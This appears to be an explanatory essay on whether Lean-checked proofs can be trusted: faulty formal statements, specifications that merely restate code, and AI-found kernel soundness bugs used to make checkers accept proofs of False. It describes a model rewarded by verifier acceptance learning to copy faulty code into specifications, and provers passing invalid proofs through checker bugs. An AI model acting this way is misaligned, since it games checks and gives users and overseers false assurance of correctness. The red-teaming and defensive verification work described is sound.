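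One software example is SP1 Hypercube, which proves that a program ran correctly on a standard type of processor. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct, announced formal proofs for 62 processor instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, reviewed the proofs and found that those for 51 instructions were complete and correct. For four instructions that load two or four bytes from memory, the specification described loading a single byte. The proofs for these four were also unfinished, but finishing them would only have established the wrong behaviour.

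### Contradictory hypotheses and added axioms

If the hypotheses of a theorem contradict each other, the theorem is true whatever it concludes. "If n is greater than 5 and less than 3, then n is prime" holds for every n, because no n meets the condition.

This happened to SP1's theorem about SLTI, an instruction that compares a number with a constant. Because of a copying mistake, the theorem required the same table entry to be both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing. Gunton reports that the corrected theorem was easy to prove, which means the instruction itself had been right. But if someone had introduced an error before the theorem was corrected, the proof would not have caught it.

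Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a subtler case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. In an early version, one problem described a word whose smallest period is N. The problem did not exclude a period of 0, which every word has in Lean, so no word met the condition and a trivial proof was enough.

If someone adds the desired result as an axiom, a prover can cite it, because the kernel accepts axioms without proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' software flagged 199 axioms or unfinished proofs in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. Added axioms are one of the easiest faults to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

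Deciding whether an added axiom is acceptable takes more work. SP1's proofs use four. Two assert that a memory check always succeeds, which Gunton considers true of this system. The developers added these two only because Lean could not evaluate a long loop. A third assumes that an optional memory protection feature is switched off, so the theorems don't apply when it is on.

### Statements that are too strong

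A translation that is stronger than the original may be false, and then a prover can't prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable benchmark statements by hand. Two older provers had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterward, one solved three and the other solved two.

In these cases the user only fails to get a proof. The risk is greater when the prover may also disprove a statement, as many benchmarks of open problems allow. If a true conjecture is mistranslated into a false statement, the prover can give a valid disproof of that statement, which looks like a counterexample to the conjecture.

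### How often translations of mathematics are wrong

Even experts make many of these mistakes. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had experts check human-written formal statements from two widely used benchmarks. They found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the statements in miniF2F (competition problems) and 38.5% of those in ProofNet (undergraduate theorems).

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found a much higher rate in miniF2F. The formal and informal versions differed for more than half of the problems, and the three researchers corrected over 300 of the 488 Lean statements. They counted both outright errors and simplifications, such as Lean versions that gave away an answer contestants had to find. *FormalRx* (2026) notes that experts often disagree about what counts as a mismatch, and finds the labelling criteria in Chen and colleagues' data inconsistent.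 So there is no single error rate, but the lowest of these figures is about one statement in six.

Models that translate mathematics into Lean also looked better than they were, because other models graded them. Ospanov and colleagues allowed Herald, a specialised model, up to 128 attempts per problem. An automated judge approved about 97% of its translations, but human reviewers approved only about 66%. The best judge model that Chen and colleagues tested was right 85.8% of the time.

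Ospanov and colleagues then measured how this affects accepted proofs. Their strongest combination of translator and prover produced proofs that Lean accepted for 77.5% of the test problems. When they gave no credit for proofs of excessively simplified versions, the figure fell to 49.2%. More than a third of the accepted proofs therefore did not solve the competition problem. In the bound above, b was 0.775 and m was about 0.28, which makes m far larger than any soundness error discussed so far.

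These were models from 2025, and newer ones probably translate better. But someone still has to find the remaining errors, and automatic tools can only narrow the search. Ammanamanchi and colleagues scanned 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements with many duplicates. Their software raised 4,833 warnings and proved that something was wrong in 398 cases. They also asked language models to look for errors in 92 problems. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

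### Specifications that copy the program

When a model writes a specification for software, it can also make the mistake of describing what the program does instead of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 1,403 programs from programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave a model the task description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. The verification tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

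With a faithful specification, an incorrect program should fail. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that was both valid and faithful, as far as Wang and colleagues could establish by running test cases. Most of the others failed verification anyway, for instance because the specification was malformed or wrong in some unrelated way. That wastes effort but doesn't mislead the user. The more serious cases are the incorrect programs that passed:

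| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Incorrect programs that passed (of 903) | Incorrect share of all that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |

With the weakest model, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong than right. The last column depends on how many programs were wrong to begin with, which here was 64%. If 10% were wrong and the pass rates stayed the same, GPT-5.5's figure in that column would be about 1.6%. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, which may have made the results worse.

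For GPT-5.5, 27 of the 33 failures came from specifications that matched the faulty program. In the other six, the specification was too weak to reveal the bug.

A specification that copies the code can be easier to prove, as one of the correct programs shows. The task was to count the cells in a diamond pattern that starts with one cell and gains a layer at each step, and the program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that repeated this formula, and Frama-C proved it at once. Given the task description as well, it defined the pattern layer by layer, as the task did. This specification was arguably more faithful, but Frama-C couldn't prove that it agreed with the formula.

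If a specification just repeats the code, it is easy to prove that the code meets it, even when the code is wrong. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, and training rewards it whenever the verifier accepts, it will tend to learn to copy the code into the specification. The specification should therefore come from someone other than the prover, or at least from a step that doesn't see the code.

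### Bugs outside the scope of the proof

Even a correct specification covers only part of the software that people run. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

This theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that leaves the data unchanged, because it doesn't require the output to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read. Tests can cover some of what such a theorem omits, and Lean's developers report in slides from June 2026 that the library also passed a test suite.

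The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. An agent running Claude ran it on malformed files more than 105 million times over about 19 hours. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which no proof covered. A 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program requested that much memory without checking the size, and crashed.

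The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then has room for 23 bytes but may write far more, which can overwrite other data. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

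The post treats the absence of memory errors in the verified code as the more remarkable result, which seems fair because ordinary compression libraries have had such errors for decades. But attackers can choose which part of a program to attack, so they will target the unverified parts.

SP1 had a bug that its theorem about the instruction JALR did not cover. JALR makes the processor jump to an address that it computes by adding two numbers. The standard requires the processor to then set the last binary digit of the sum to zero, but SP1 skipped this step. If the sum is 1,001, a standard processor jumps to address 1,000. SP1 instead checked whether 1,001 was a multiple of 4 and, since it isn't, failed to produce a proof. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, so it did not apply to this input. A standard set of processor tests revealed the bug, and Succinct fixed it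 in the next release.

The JALR bug was a failure of completeness, since it stopped SP1 from certifying some correct runs. Gunton doesn't count it as an error in the proofs, because the project set out to prove only soundness. An attacker could still use the bug to halt a service.

### Can people audit the statement instead?

A common reply is that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can read it even when they can't read the proof. Reading the statement works well for famous conjectures. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* reports that the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, have checked its statements of well-known problems such as Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. The definitions in these statements also appear in many other theorems, where a mistake would soon cause problems.

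It helps to write the statement before the proof, because then nobody can adjust it to suit the prover. In 2026 AI systems and mathematicians confirmed two major results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, by proving statements that were already in the Formal Conjectures collection. For FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 formal problems, Bloom chose the version of each problem and reviewed every machine-translated statement. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

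A statement that experts have checked can still be narrower than the public's idea of the problem. OpenAI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize question lists four alternatives, and this result establishes two of them. It doesn't settle the other two, which concern fluids with no outside force.

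Auditors can test a statement as well as read it. Testing whether the original sorting specification accepts an empty output for the input 2, 1 would have exposed the gap immediately. More than a third of the 7,559 statements in Formal Conjectures are tests of this kind or basic facts about the definitions. Its maintainers regularly run an AI prover on the open problems, and they report that the proofs and disproofs it finds mostly reveal faulty statements. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a good reason to recheck the statement.

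These checks find many errors. Formal Conjectures requires human review of every contribution, yet its contributors have still had to correct 291 faulty statements. Results improve when people concentrate on a few statements. Reviewers read all 44 number-sequence conjectures that the AI agent of May 2026 had settled and found no translation errors. However, *OEIS Open* (2026), which built a benchmark from the full set of conjectures, says that some translations in that set are likely wrong.

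Auditing the formal statement is harder for less famous results. In a discussion that Rute (2025) started under the title *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, the mathematician Timothy Chow distinguished a well-known conjecture from an ordinary lemma in a new paper. He argued that an average referee would find it very hard to check that the Lean version of such a lemma matches the text. The model may also have written the formal statement itself. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) reports that the system AxiomProver received a conjecture in ordinary language and produced both the formal statement and the proof. Lean checked the proof, but a person still had to compare the statement with the conjecture.

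A short statement may also depend on long definitions. Formal Conjectures needs 251 files of definitions and basic results that Mathlib doesn't yet include, and a mistake in any of them can change what a one-line theorem means.

With large systems, the statement itself becomes long. To audit SP1's theorems, a reader has to check a formal description of the processor, the tools that translated it and SP1's code into Lean, four axioms, and a different list of hypotheses for each group of instructions. Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks used a language model to go through them, and it found the empty SLTI theorem and the wrong load sizes. Someone who read only the lists of hypotheses would have missed both.

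Succinct has tried to make this work easier for VEIL, a protocol that adds privacy to certain proof systems. AI models wrote most of the Lean code. The audit document, *VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, sets each definition and theorem from the paper beside its Lean version and marks the cryptographic assumptions. It warns that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match the paper or any working software, so people have to check that they do.

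Readers must check which random challenges the Lean version assumes a cheating prover has seen before it sends each message. If the Lean version assumed fewer than the prover has really seen, the soundness theorem could have a valid proof and still not rule out real attacks, such as the one in the sum-check example.

Reading a specification carefully doesn't reliably reveal what it leaves out. Metz, writing in The New York Times about companies that use AI to verify software, notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. Gunton recommends combining proofs with tests and stating a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts. Gunton also recommends that both an AI and people who didn't write the proofs review them before a company announces what it has verified.

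## How far can the proof checker itself be trusted?

Even a correct statement is no help if the checker accepts invalid proofs of it. A proof assistant's worst failure is to accept a *proof of False*, which is a proof of something that can't be true, such as 0 = 1. In the logic of these systems, every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone with one accepted proof of False can add a line to it and get an accepted proof of any theorem.

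### What a kernel does

Most of a proof assistant is software that helps people write proofs, such as an editor and search procedures that fill in missing steps. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, users don't need to trust any of this software. If a search procedure produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

In Lean, a statement is a *type* and a proof is an expression of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If f is such a function and a is a proof of A, then f(a) is a proof of B. The kernel can confirm this by comparing the type that f expects with the type of a. If a is a proof of some other statement C, the kernel rejects f(a).

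A complete kernel needs more code than this one rule suggests. According to ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it has to simplify expressions, work out their types, and decide when two expressions count as equal. It also has to handle *inductive types*, which users define by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The kernel generates the rule for proofs by induction from each such definition. Lean's kernel can also include special code for calculating with numbers and text.

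### The LCF design and the de Bruijn criterion

There are two main ways to make sure that every theorem has passed through the kernel.

In the 1970s, Robin Milner developed a way to ensure that only a proof assistant's kernel can create theorems. He developed it for a proof assistant called LCF and designed the programming language ML to support it. Paulson (2026) describes the method in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. In an LCF-style system such as Isabelle, "theorem" is an *abstract type*, so only a few functions inside the kernel can create a theorem. One of these functions takes the theorems "if A, then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A search procedure can have 10,000 lines of code and call these functions in any order, but it can't bypass them to make a theorem, because the ML compiler rejects code that would create one directly. The system doesn't have to store the proof, since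 the existence of the theorem shows that the kernel performed every step.

The *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, requires a system to write out a complete proof that a separate, simple program can recheck. Lean and Rocq follow this criterion. A sceptical user can write a new checker and run it on another computer, without having to trust the software that produced the proof.

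Written-out proofs can be very long. In Lean's export format, the fact that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 takes 572 lines, including the definitions it depends on. An LCF system avoids writing them out, but the prover's code then runs in the same process as the kernel, and only the programming language keeps them apart. For an untrusted AI prover, the de Bruijn approach has the advantage that the user can throw away the prover's code and keep only the proof.

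### What else has to work

The kernel is only part of the trusted base. Several other things have to work too:

- The compiler has to translate the kernel's source code correctly, and the runtime has to handle memory and large numbers without errors.
- The hardware has to run the program without errors. A second run on another machine guards against random faults, but not against a design flaw that both processors share.
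- The kernel has to read its input correctly. If the part that reads the file misinterprets it, the kernel may check a different theorem.
- The text on the screen has to match the expression that the kernel checked. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a file could display a weak statement as if it were a strong one.

Lean has an option called *native evaluation*, in which the kernel accepts the result of a compiled program without repeating the calculation. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used this option and a runtime bug to get Lean to accept a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof is famously long (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms included an extra entry for native evaluation, so a careful user could have seen that the proof relied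 on the compiler.

### Lean's ladder of checks

The Lean Language Reference describes four increasingly strict checks. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit the system. It treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious, whatever the model's intent.

| Check | What it involves | Threat it addresses |
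|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | the kernel has accepted the proof of this theorem | unfinished proofs and honest bugs in search procedures |
| List of axioms | Lean lists every axiom that the theorem and its supporting results use | gaps in the supporting results, and added axioms |
| lean4checker | a separate program replays the stored proofs through the kernel | bugs in how Lean passes proofs to the kernel, and code that adds theorems without checking them |
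| comparator | several kernels check an exported proof against a trusted statement | deliberately deceptive proofs, and bugs in some of the kernels |

The third check, lean4checker, still trusts the format of the stored files, which an attacker could corrupt. The user must also build the project to create those files, and building a Lean project can run any code its author put there. A determined attacker could use that code to take over the computer, and then no later check on that computer could be trusted.

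Comparator deals with this as follows:

1. The user writes a *challenge* file in a trusted environment. It contains the theorem's statement, with a gap where the proof should be.
2. The prover submits a file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the prover's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data.
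4. Outside the sandbox, comparator confirms that the statement and all its definitions match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every selected kernel accepts it.

For any proof that might be malicious, the manual recommends comparator's strictest mode, which uses several kernels written by different people. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator's own code and the sandbox, and to assume that no single proof can exploit bugs in all the kernels at once.

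### AI models search for kernel bugs

Until 2026 this assumption caused little concern. Breitner (2026), who works for the organisation that develops Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel over many years. He says that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and also began to write so many long proofs that people wondered whether a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics.

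In March 2026, experts guided Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a search for bugs in several kernels. It found seven proofs of False that Rocq accepted, but none that Lean's official kernel accepted. It also found two that nanoda accepted, a Lean kernel Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one that lean4lean accepted, a Lean kernel Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, concluded that independent kernels protect against each other's errors. The results support this. The official kernel must have rejected all three proofs that the other two kernels wrongly accepted, because otherwise the search would have counted those proofs against it too.

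The official kernel's clean record ended after four months, when Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug on 22 July that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), malicious code could exploit the bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had easier ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect comparator, because comparator exports the proof and checks it elsewhere.

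### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug was more serious. The *Collatz conjecture* concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Nobody has proved it, and extensive testing has found no exception.

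Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, which he published on 25 July. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the proof, although it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers published a fix within an hour, according to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

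The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the kernel's check of certain *nested* inductive types was incomplete. A nested type uses itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Unlike the previous week's bug, it could let an invalid proof pass comparator, because the fault was in the proof itself and remained in the exported file.

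Nanoda did not have this bug, but the older version had a different one. Normally two unrelated bugs don't help an attacker, because each kernel rejects the step that the other wrongly accepts. But the nature of the Lean bug made it possible to write one proof that exploited both. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, about a week before the Lean bug was reported, so the newest version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

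Lean's developers then searched for similar problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel, five of which fixed known soundness bugs, including the two from July. Only the Collatz bug and one other could get past comparator, and only if the user relied on the official kernel alone. Most of the remaining changes added checks as a precaution. The next version fixed three more soundness issues, which OpenAI found by having AI attack the kernel. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent used one of them to construct two different proofs of False.

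Kernel bugs also appear in other systems. Paulson, a long-time developer of Isabelle, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in it too.

These were deliberate searches. Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced faulty proofs that passed because of a bug in Lean's front end, but there is no evidence that it was looking for one.

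### Do kernels fail independently?

The case for running several kernels is that, as Hindustan Times puts it, a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Let p be the chance that a given kernel has an exploitable bug of its own, and let c be the chance of a flaw that affects every kernel. If the separate bugs are independent, the chance that all n kernels have an exploitable flaw is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

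If p were 10% and c were 1%, the result would be 10.9% with one kernel, about 2% with two, and just over 1% with five. Adding kernels soon makes little difference because almost all the remaining risk comes from shared flaws.

Proof checkers can share flaws when one copies code from another. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had adapted its code for inductive types from the official version. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation".

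Kernels can also share flaws when their developers work from the same reference. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a forum discussion among Lean users, Breitner (2026) noted that developers of other kernels had no clear specification to follow. He asked whether the official kernel should serve as the specification, including its odd behaviour in unusual cases. If it does, a careful programmer may reproduce its mistakes without copying any code.

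Even programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Lean's kernels show a similar pattern. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, tests 36 checkers on files they should accept and files they should reject. In late November 2026, six of them accepted the same invalid proof involving nested inductive types. The six were written in five programming languages, though four of them appear from their names to be two versions each of two programs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all rejected the proof.

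The same AI models can also look for bugs in every kernel. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that his proof appeared so soon after the nanoda bug became public, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested to de Moura that the proof appeared when it did because models had become strong enough to find the Lean bug. If so, unrelated bugs in different kernels may be found within the same few weeks, and users could face several exploitable kernels at once.

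De Moura still thinks the case supports using independent kernels, because the false disproof needed two separate bugs. He adds that users need the current version of each kernel. That seems right, because an outdated kernel can be worse than one with an unknown bug, since the published fix may show an attacker what to exploit.

### Paulson's criticism

Paulson draws a different lesson from the Collatz case. He says he knows of no instance where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs takes a lot of memory, and he thinks the second check has brought little benefit in return. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

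The later release notes list two bugs that could fool the official kernel but not an up-to-date nanoda, which is evidence that a second check can be useful. But Lean's developers and others found these bugs by looking for them, rather than by running nanoda on an ordinary proof, so Paulson's historical point may still stand.

He also objects to how much the Lean kernel contains. He points out that for most of the twentieth century logicians assumed as few axioms as they could and derived the rest of mathematics from them. Systems such as Isabelle handle inductive types similarly. Code outside the kernel constructs each new type from simpler ones and proves that it has the expected properties. A mistake in that code makes the proof fail but can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean's kernel accepts inductive types directly, so a mistake in the same kind of code can make the whole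 system unsound.

Breitner thinks people have exaggerated the concerns about nested inductive types. Lean's kernel reduces these types to simpler ones by a method that always seemed plausible to him, although the code needs complicated bookkeeping. This defends Lean's logic but doesn't address Paulson's complaint that the bookkeeping is in the part everyone has to trust.

Breitner's work suggests that Lean could move much of it out of the kernel. In August he announced a program that builds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and writes ordinary Lean proofs of the rules that the kernel would otherwise supply. Lean's developers are also simplifying the official kernel and working on smaller ones.

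### Does "small" mean "sound"?

People can read a small kernel, rewrite it in another language and perhaps prove it correct. But the events of 2026 show that size alone is a poor guide to soundness. Nanoda only checks proofs, which Bailey says lets him keep its data structures simple, but the March search found more bugs in it than in the official kernel. Breitner wrote a deliberately basic kernel that supports only part of Lean, and said it should be sound for that part but probably wasn't.

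A kernel's clean record also depends on how hard people have tried to break it. Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing in Lean's official kernel in March, but by mid-October the developers had fixed at least eight soundness bugs. Several of the fixes involved inductive types, one of the more complicated parts of the kernel. A feature's complexity may therefore be a better guide to where bugs are likely to be than the total length of the code.

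The same caution applies to the Arena's results. In late November, 27 of the 36 checkers accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, but developers can download most of these tests and correct their programs until they pass. New bugs may be of a kind no test covers. A safe-sounding design is not enough either. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel, written entirely by an AI agent, as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but the kernel accepted two of the invalid proofs.

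### Kernels with a proof of correctness

A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody has thought to test. The main example in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) is con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved correct under Breitner's supervision.

The correctness proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each expression of that type as an element of the set. A Lean proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves, so a statement with a proof corresponds to a nonempty set. The correctness theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation. False corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, because that proof would have to be an element of the empty set.

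Breitner first tried to make the checker justify each step as it ran. Whenever the checker simplified an expression e to e′, it also had to prove in a small set-theory system that both stood for the same set. Whenever it decided that e had type t, it had to prove that the set for e was an element of the set for t. The program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow. Con-leche has a general proof that covers every run in advance, so it doesn't repeat this work. In the Arena's measurements, it checks all of Mathlib in about half the computing time the official kernel needs.

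The correctness proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's source code, but not in the compiler or runtime it depends on. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, which comes with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler too, so a user who runs both kernels is well protected against this kind of error.

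Carneiro's lean4lean is an older project with a similar aim. The correctness proof for lean4lean didn't cover inductive types at the time of the Collatz bug. De Moura notes that anyone trying to complete that part would have discovered the bug, because the theorem would have been false for the existing code. In October he expected the proof to be finished within a few months. By early December, AI had reportedly completed the remaining theory, but nobody had published it.

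| Kernel | What the proof establishes | What the user still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | everything it accepts has an interpretation in set theory | the set theory, the kernel that checked the proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-ron | it follows con-leche's algorithm | con-leche's proof, the tool that connects the Rust code to Lean, and Rust's compiler and runtime |
| lean4lean | its algorithm follows a formal account of Lean's logic (incomplete in October 2026) | the same kinds of things as con-leche, once the proof is complete |

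The theorem about con-leche concerns soundness, so it doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. In the Arena, con-leche declined to judge 6 of the 150 files it should have accepted. For a user who wants to avoid false theorems, failing to accept a valid proof is safer than accepting an invalid one.

Lean now ships with four proof checkers besides its official kernel (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron), and a single command can recheck a project with all of them. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of continuing with a wrong result. But de Moura warns that the present method doesn't work for the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The method has to export and recheck everything each time, so his team is working on a more compact format and on ways to check only what has changed.

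### Who checks the checker?

Lean's official kernel checked the correctness proof of con-leche, a verified kernel, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. Con-leche is still useful because the official kernel has to be right about only one fixed proof, which anyone can recheck with other kernels, and con-leche can then check any number of new ones. Claude helped write both con-leche and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people used it to check. The check was not circular, because people had written the official kernel that checked con-leche.

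The user eventually has to accept a kernel without a proof that it is correct. Adding another verified checker only postpones this, since some program or person has to check that checker's correctness proof too.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets a further limit, which applies even if every program works perfectly. It states that a consistent system of rules that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, as long as a computer could list its axioms. Call Lean's logic L, and suppose that a kernel accepts every proof that is valid in L. The argument then has three steps:

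1. If L could prove that this kernel never accepts a proof of False, L would also prove that no valid proof of False exists in L.
2. That is the same as proving that L is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, L can do this only if it is inconsistent.

A proof from within the system would not be reassuring in any case, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency.

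Con-leche's proof avoids the problem by assuming that a certain set theory is consistent. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* notes that Lean's logic is slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The proof therefore needs a somewhat stronger theory. Mathematicians have studied such theories for decades without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence of consistency but not a proof.

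How much the user has to assume also depends on the theorem. Some statements have the form "every number passes a certain test", where a computer can run the test on any given number. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that if Lean's logic is consistent, any statement of this kind that it proves is true. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would fail, and Lean could prove this by trying every pair of smaller primes. A Lean proof of the conjecture would then contradict that result, so Lean's logic would be inconsistent.

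The Collatz conjecture has a different form, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a starting number may need. If some number never reached 1, running the procedure would never show this, since the next step might always reach 1. A consistent system could "disprove" the conjecture when it is true. To trust such a disproof, the user has to assume that Lean's logic proves only true statements about numbers, which is a stronger assumption than that it never contradicts itself.

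## Is a checked proof enough if nobody can read it?

People can accept a proof that none of them has read if the statement is right and the checkers are sound. Mathematicians have accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, in this way. It has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the *zeta function*, which takes a complex number s (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and encodes how the primes are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at all the other zeros, the real part of s is 1/2.

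If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it limits the error in estimates of how many primes there are below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula misses the exact number by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the hypothesis would limit the error at a trillion to about 1.1 million and give a similar limit for every larger number.

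Alpöge released a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, which ran past 250,000 pages. Reading it at a page a minute, 40 hours a week, would take two years. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

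### How mathematicians checked the code

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: Is the statement correct? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added it to the library along with the theory of the zeta function. The statement covers every complex number s where the zeta function is zero, except the negative even integers and s = 1. Ordinary mathematics leaves the function undefined at 1, but Lean gives it a value there. Volunteers also read the underlying definitions.

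A theorem's familiar name is not enough to show that it states the familiar result. Someone once asked the Lean community to check a project that had no new axioms and no gaps. It contained a theorem called "RH", but that theorem did not state the Riemann hypothesis.

A known consequence provided another test of the statement. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). For n = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers derived Robin's inequality by combining Alpöge's theorem with existing Lean code, and that comparator accepted the result. If Mathlib's statement had been weaker than the real hypothesis, this derivation would probably have failed.

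Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without errors and published a log of his checks. Dozens of other people also rebuilt the project, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which ruled out a secret change to the definition of the zeta function. A second build, in a sandbox with no network connection, exported exactly the same proof as the first.

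Successful compilation doesn't show what a project has proved, so two separate tools compared the proof's five main theorems with trusted statements. One theorem is the Riemann hypothesis itself. The other four extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The theorems don't cover the wider families of functions that people often include in the "generalised" hypothesis.

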